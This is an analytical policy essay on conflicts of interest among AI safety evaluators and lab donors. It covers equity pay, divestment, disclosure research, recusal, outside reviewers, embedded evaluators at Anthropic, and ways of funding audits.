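*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) rejects as "clearly false" several versions of the charge that companies exaggerate the danger of AI, whether to make their products sound powerful, to distract from harms AI is already doing, or to keep out competitors.

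He argued that experts with no connection to the large companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both become campaigners. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

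This is good evidence that companies did not invent the concern, though weaker evidence that the people who hold it are financially independent. Many academics have received money from technology companies, and Hinton spent about ten years at Google before he left in 2023. But a financial interest in AI would normally give these researchers a reason to play down the danger, and Hinton became more outspoken after he resigned.

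Alexander also pointed out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that competing labs would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

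Amodei is very unlikely to have made up these fears to protect a company he would not start until 2021, and his proposals today resemble what he wanted in 2017. But Sacks conceded in March that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, and Karpf wrote that Amodei believed what he was saying. They object to the rules he proposes, so evidence that he is sincere does not answer their criticism.

Alexander's remaining reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" as a business strategy. This has some support. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Asking the government for power to block one's own products is also a dangerous way to hurt competitors, particularly for a company that has fought that government in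 court. Anthropic has already accepted some of the disadvantages of slowing down, as VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

The business argument is stronger against the claim that companies want to scare customers into buying than against the claim that they want to influence regulation. A company that expects new laws anyway has a commercial reason to help write them. A company ahead of its rivals may also gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because it can spend less to keep its lead.

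### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

People with sincere beliefs and people with financial interests often support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when legal shops were closed. A company that fears AI and also sells it can be in both positions. It could profit from a law it sincerely supports, and the only way to find out whether it would is to look at each proposal.

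| Proposal that Amodei or Anthropic has supported | Likely commercial effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Probably helps it against large rivals, because it already does much of this |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next | Unclear, since it delays Anthropic's models but also its rivals' |
| Government power to block training or release | Probably harmful, and hard to predict |
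| Letting states pass stricter laws, and keeping companies liable for harm | Harmful, because it adds costs and legal risks |
| Tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China | Helpful, because it weakens Chinese competitors |

Karpf's claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic therefore seems too strong for the November plan, although it fits some parts. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the start-up with $20 million of revenue would not have to meet them.

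Exemptions weaken Sacks's argument about fixed costs, but they can make a safety law less effective. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A law that covered those models would protect more people from misuse but also burden the companies that compete with the large labs. A researcher who recommends such a law could be right about the danger and still help Anthropic, and readers would have good reason to want to know if she owned shares in the company.

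Kahn thought Sacks was presenting a false choice between regulation and competition. Restaurants in San Francisco have to follow food-safety rules that large chains can probably afford more easily, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Regulation therefore need not end competition, but the comparison may understate the risk to competition in AI. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so AI has few competitors to begin with, and losing one or two would matter more.

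A company's public position can also differ from the laws it drafts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill contained new federal safety rules but would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz, who usually favours AI regulation, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models.

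Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He argued that its costly choices for safety far outweighed Calvin's examples, citing its support for SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had cost the company a lot, but thought that in several cases it had little choice.

About a month later, in the plan that Sacks attacked, Amodei wrote that any federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The change would make the law more expensive for Anthropic, and it came after outside critics had objected publicly. This suggests that independent policy researchers can push a company's proposals away from its commercial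 interest if they see the text early enough.

Details that a bill may leave open, such as evaluators' pay, can matter as much as its main provisions. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, but Karpf asked who would pay them. If the money came from people invested in Anthropic, the evaluators would share its conflict of interest. If they earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's employees, he expected them to apply for jobs at the company, and the legislation could then end up training its future staff instead of restraining it.

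## Which remedies reduce these conflicts, and what do they cost?

Labs could pay evaluators without giving them shares, or have outsiders who own no shares do the evaluations. Researchers could also sell their shares, disclose them, or step aside from some decisions. The remedies that are easiest to adopt tend to leave most of the conflict in place, while the strictest exclude people with useful experience.

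### Paying evaluators without shares

In his reply to Adam Scholl, Joe Carlsmith distinguished four policies that a lab or its staff could adopt.

| Policy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equity for any employee | Everyone's new stakes in the share price, including managers' | Salaries, loyalty and pressure from investors | A lot of cash, and recruits who prefer labs that offer shares |
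| Cash of equal value for safety staff only | Evaluators' new stakes | Managers' and colleagues' stakes | The lab has to decide who counts as safety staff |
| Lower pay for safety staff, without equity | Evaluators' new stakes | Managers' and colleagues' stakes | Good researchers may choose other work |
| Informal pressure on safety staff to refuse equity | The stakes of those who comply | The stakes of those who don't | The most conscientious people lose the most money |

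No frontier lab appears to have adopted any of these policies for its evaluators. OpenAI once came close to giving nobody equity, because until 2019 it was a nonprofit with no shares. It still hired leading researchers, partly by paying high salaries. But it then set up a for-profit arm, in part because it needed money to attract and keep staff.

Paying safety staff in cash instead of equity of the same value, as Scholl proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, looks like the best of the four remedies. One commenter estimated that doing this for a thousand mid-level employees would cost a lab about $600 million a year, but few employees evaluate risks. If each evaluator receives $630,000 of equity a year, as estimated earlier, replacing it with cash for 100 evaluators would cost $63 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate.

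Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Engineers, policy staff and executives all contribute to a release decision, and a strict boundary would discourage people from moving into evaluation if it meant giving up future shares. Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares could make their findings more trustworthy, but the executives who act on those findings and make the final decision would keep their equity, so their motives would not change.

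"Equal value" is also hard to define. Staff who expect the shares to keep rising would see the same amount in cash as a pay cut. Since November, an evaluator paid in cash could buy Anthropic shares, so the company would have to forbid that. If the company spread each year's cash over the next four years to keep her from leaving, she would still lose money by resigning in protest.

Lower pay would probably attract people who care more about safety than money. But by the earlier estimates, losing the equity would cut a researcher's pay by about two-thirds, which could drive good researchers into other work, as Carlsmith feared. Informal pressure could also drive them away. It has the least effect on the people who most want the money, and outsiders can't tell who has complied.

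### Getting rid of shares

Changing future pay does not affect the shares employees already own. Selling them all is the cleanest remedy, and Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings before he led Britain's AI taskforce. Dan Hendrycks gave his start-up equity away. An employee under a lock-up cannot sell or give away shares until it ends, and anyone who sells early gives up any later gains.

US government officials who have to sell shares can postpone the tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Lab employees and nonprofit evaluators don't get this relief. Extending it to outside evaluators would make it cheaper for former lab staff to become independent, though it would mostly help people who are already rich.

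Binding pledges leave the charities with a stake in the share price until they sell the shares. A pledge would therefore do more for an evaluator's independence if the charity had to sell as soon as it could. The charity would then miss any further rise in the price, which is a real cost if the donor is right about AI.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling them what the trust holds. This suits a politician with a varied portfolio but does little for an evaluator who puts in $10 million of her employer's shares, because she knows what is in the trust. Under US ethics rules, an official therefore still has a conflict over the original assets until the trustee sells them or their value falls below $1,000.

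Selling shares on a fixed schedule is more practical. If the same evaluator arranged in advance to sell a tenth of her original shares every three months, and the price stayed constant, her stake would fall to $6 million after a year and to zero after two and a half years. Many American executives already use such plans, because a plan made before they have inside information helps defend them against insider trading charges.

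An evaluator who must sell her shares on a preset schedule can't rush to sell when she finds a dangerous fault. But she gains if bad news comes out after her last sale, so the schedule could give her a reason to delay a warning. A faster schedule shortens the period before her last sale, and she could stay out of release decisions until it ends.

### Does disclosure help?

Disclosing a conflict takes little effort and doesn't exclude anyone. It works only if readers discount what the conflicted person says, or if people avoid conflicts they would be embarrassed to disclose. Experiments suggest that readers don't discount such statements enough.

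Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had participants estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, and an adviser who had examined it more closely suggested a figure. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, while other advisers earned more when the estimates were high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

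| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the biased advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted their advisers less, guessing about $6 below the suggestion, compared with $3.35 below it for those who didn't know. But this extra discount of about $2.70 was smaller than the increase in the suggestions, so disclosure left their guesses even higher.

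The researchers proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel that disclosing a conflict gives them moral permission to be biased, or they may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms and again found that disclosure could backfire. The researchers still favoured transparency, as long as people could understand the disclosure and nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict.

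Other evidence is more mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but studied advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. AI evaluators' bias is more likely to be unintentional, so those results probably apply less to them.

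The most useful result for AI is that, in experiments, advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it, because they could then tell clients that they had nothing to declare. A lab that published its evaluators' financial holdings might therefore persuade some of them to sell. It could publish broad ranges to protect their privacy.

Unlike the estimators in these experiments, readers of a safety report can also get a second opinion. For a government that learns of an evaluator's shares, that is probably more reliable than guessing how much to discount the first opinion.

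### Recusal and waiting periods

Recusal takes a decision away from someone with a stake in it without costing that person money. It is impractical in a job like Collin Burns's, where much of the work involves one company. It works best when someone equally well informed has no stake, but at a frontier lab, nearly everyone who could replace a conflicted evaluator also owns shares.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly deals with this problem. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees, who have no financial stake, can refuse in these cases, but otherwise they receive the report only after the executives have approved it. They also depend on evidence that shareholders have gathered, so it matters that Anthropic gave them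 the power to order an outside review in April 2026.

Waiting periods address conflicts created by the prospect of future jobs, which neither cash pay nor divestment affects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and labs. The paper's lead organisation is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs.

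If evaluators had to wait a year before joining a lab, someone at the top of the UK AI Security Institute's pay range would forgo about $760,000, on the earlier estimates. Some good people might refuse to become evaluators on those terms. California law also voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, and many of these organisations are based there.

US financial law avoids that difficulty by restricting the audit firm. If a member of the audit team becomes a company's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the firm generally cannot audit that company until a year has passed. Copying this rule for AI could backfire, because a lab could disqualify its toughest evaluator by hiring one of the evaluator's staff, and there are few other evaluators to take over.

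Waiting periods for former lab employees would also shrink a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of frontier models full-time from outside the labs. They suggest that if a long wait would exclude too many of these evaluators, recent lab employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

### Rules for outside reviewers

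The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy bans reviewers with a financial interest in the company. The ban covers the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and everyone above them in its management. This removes equity conflicts but doesn't stop Anthropic from paying the reviewer. The policy also says that reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Under a literal reading, an organisation that received 90 percent of its income from labs could qualify.

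Under the February version, Anthropic chose the reviewers after consulting the board and the Trust. By the July version, it needed the Trust's approval. This is a significant improvement because the Trust's members, who own no Anthropic shares, can now reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company.

The policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. The February version required it only if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, and the public version of the risk report omitted so much that an outside researcher couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, and METR reviewed several of its risk reports over the past year.

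AVERI's proposed standards cover more kinds of conflict:

- Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit. Other members of the team may own some but have to disclose them.
- Payment does not depend on the result.
- An audit firm does not rely heavily on one client, and keeps its audits separate from consulting.
- Public registers list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.
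- Standard contracts make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

This proposal is weaker than Anthropic's rule because it lets junior team members own shares. Brundage and colleagues defend this exception by arguing that many experts hold equity in frontier labs and may be unable to sell it quickly. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors.

The limit on how much an auditor can rely on one client is also hard to apply in AI. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for six frontier labs and earned the same from each would get about 17 percent of its fees from each lab. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

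AVERI has conflicts of its own. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that AI company employees provided part of its first $7.5 million. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. But the standards don't look like an attempt to help auditors make money easily, because they would also restrict those organisations.

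### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included the proposal among its principles for legislation.

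Anthropic began with two quite different organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also provides desks and equipment and can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

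METR refuses money from AI companies, so payment is not the main worry. But it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

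The objection about authority is the most serious of the three. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low. But if METR found a much more damaging fault, the company could end its access. A law requiring labs to give evaluators access would remove that power, but friendships would remain a problem under any rule that covers only money.

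The other organisation, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious financial conflict. It is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a shared pool or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet.

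Accenture would easily pass a test based on the share of its income that comes from one client. Even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its wider business with Anthropic is a bigger concern. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

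### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by that date. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

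The accord extends outside auditing to companies that have done less of it than Anthropic. But none of the published deadlines covers who pays the auditors, what shares they may own or when they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that already does a lot of business with it. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

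Independence rules would cost little to add. The companies could adopt AVERI's standards, or at least publish each auditor's fee, financial stakes and other business with the company.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

Evaluators who own no shares still have a reason to please whoever can hire them again. The table compares the main ways of choosing and paying evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main conflict that remains |
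|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture wants to keep the contract and its other business |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic can end the access |
| US financial audit | The company's independent directors | The company | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Pooled levy | A regulator or industry body | All the labs | The pool shrinks if the whole industry does |
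| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Officials may want a particular answer, and staff may want lab jobs |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer can ignore harms it doesn't cover |

Companies pay the firms that audit their finances, which creates a conflict of interest that rules can only partly reduce. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients, required lead partners to rotate, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such rules make misconduct riskier, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess.

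The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 factories. For about half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

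The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. A judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is also hard to check, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again. Even so, the results are a good reason to try a pool with assigned evaluators for AI.

A levy could be small. If Anthropic paid 0.1 percent of its revenue at the August rate, it would contribute $65 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million, or about $86 million, so one lab could fund three-quarters of a similar body. Making every lab pay would be difficult. The labs' voluntary AI Safety Fund started with little more than $10 million. If the labs also controlled the body that spent the levy, they could jointly choose lenient evaluators.

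Government funding removes the labs' control over evaluators' pay, and the British institute shows that such funding can support serious technical work. But it also leaves evaluators open to political pressure, as the US centre's recent history suggests, and civil service salaries make lab jobs tempting. A legally independent body funded by a levy could pay more and would depend less on annual budgets.

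Insurers want accurate estimates because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive works well for ordinary failures but badly for the worst ones, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, and it would pay no claims after human extinction.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular way to pay auditors because there is so little evidence. They want urgent research and some progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Six labs hiring auditors at about the same time would be a good opportunity to compare payment methods, but only if some of the labs agreed to let an outsider choose and pay their auditors.

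### Making donors less influential

Donors who own AI shares could keep giving but let other people decide where the money goes. Transformer names Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as organisations that advise such donors or pool their money. Pooling hides the donors' identities from the nonprofits, but the pool's managers still know who they are.

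A fund could be more independent if donors committed money for several years and had no say over individual grants. The fund could also sell donated shares as soon as any lock-up allowed, and appoint some grantmakers from outside the small group that now evaluates most AI safety proposals. Long grants would help too, because an evaluator with five years of funding can publish a hostile report in the first year without risking the next year's salaries.

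Under these arrangements, donors who can't direct their money may give less, and grantmakers from outside the field may back weak projects. A nonprofit with guaranteed funding can also do poor work for longer before anyone stops paying for it. Funders could compromise by guaranteeing most of the money and making the rest depend on a review by people who hold no AI shares.

Public grant records would show whether donors with AI shares avoid funding the industry's critics. US private foundations already list their grants in their tax returns. Anthropic's founders and employees could publish the grants they recommend through donor-advised funds and state whether they still owned shares at the time.

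Publishing the records would bring donors more requests for money and expose unpopular choices. It would also show nonprofits whom to please, which is one reason some donors prefer to stay anonymous. Donors could reduce that problem by publishing two or three years late. Researchers could still look for a pattern, but the names would be less useful to a nonprofit seeking its next grant.
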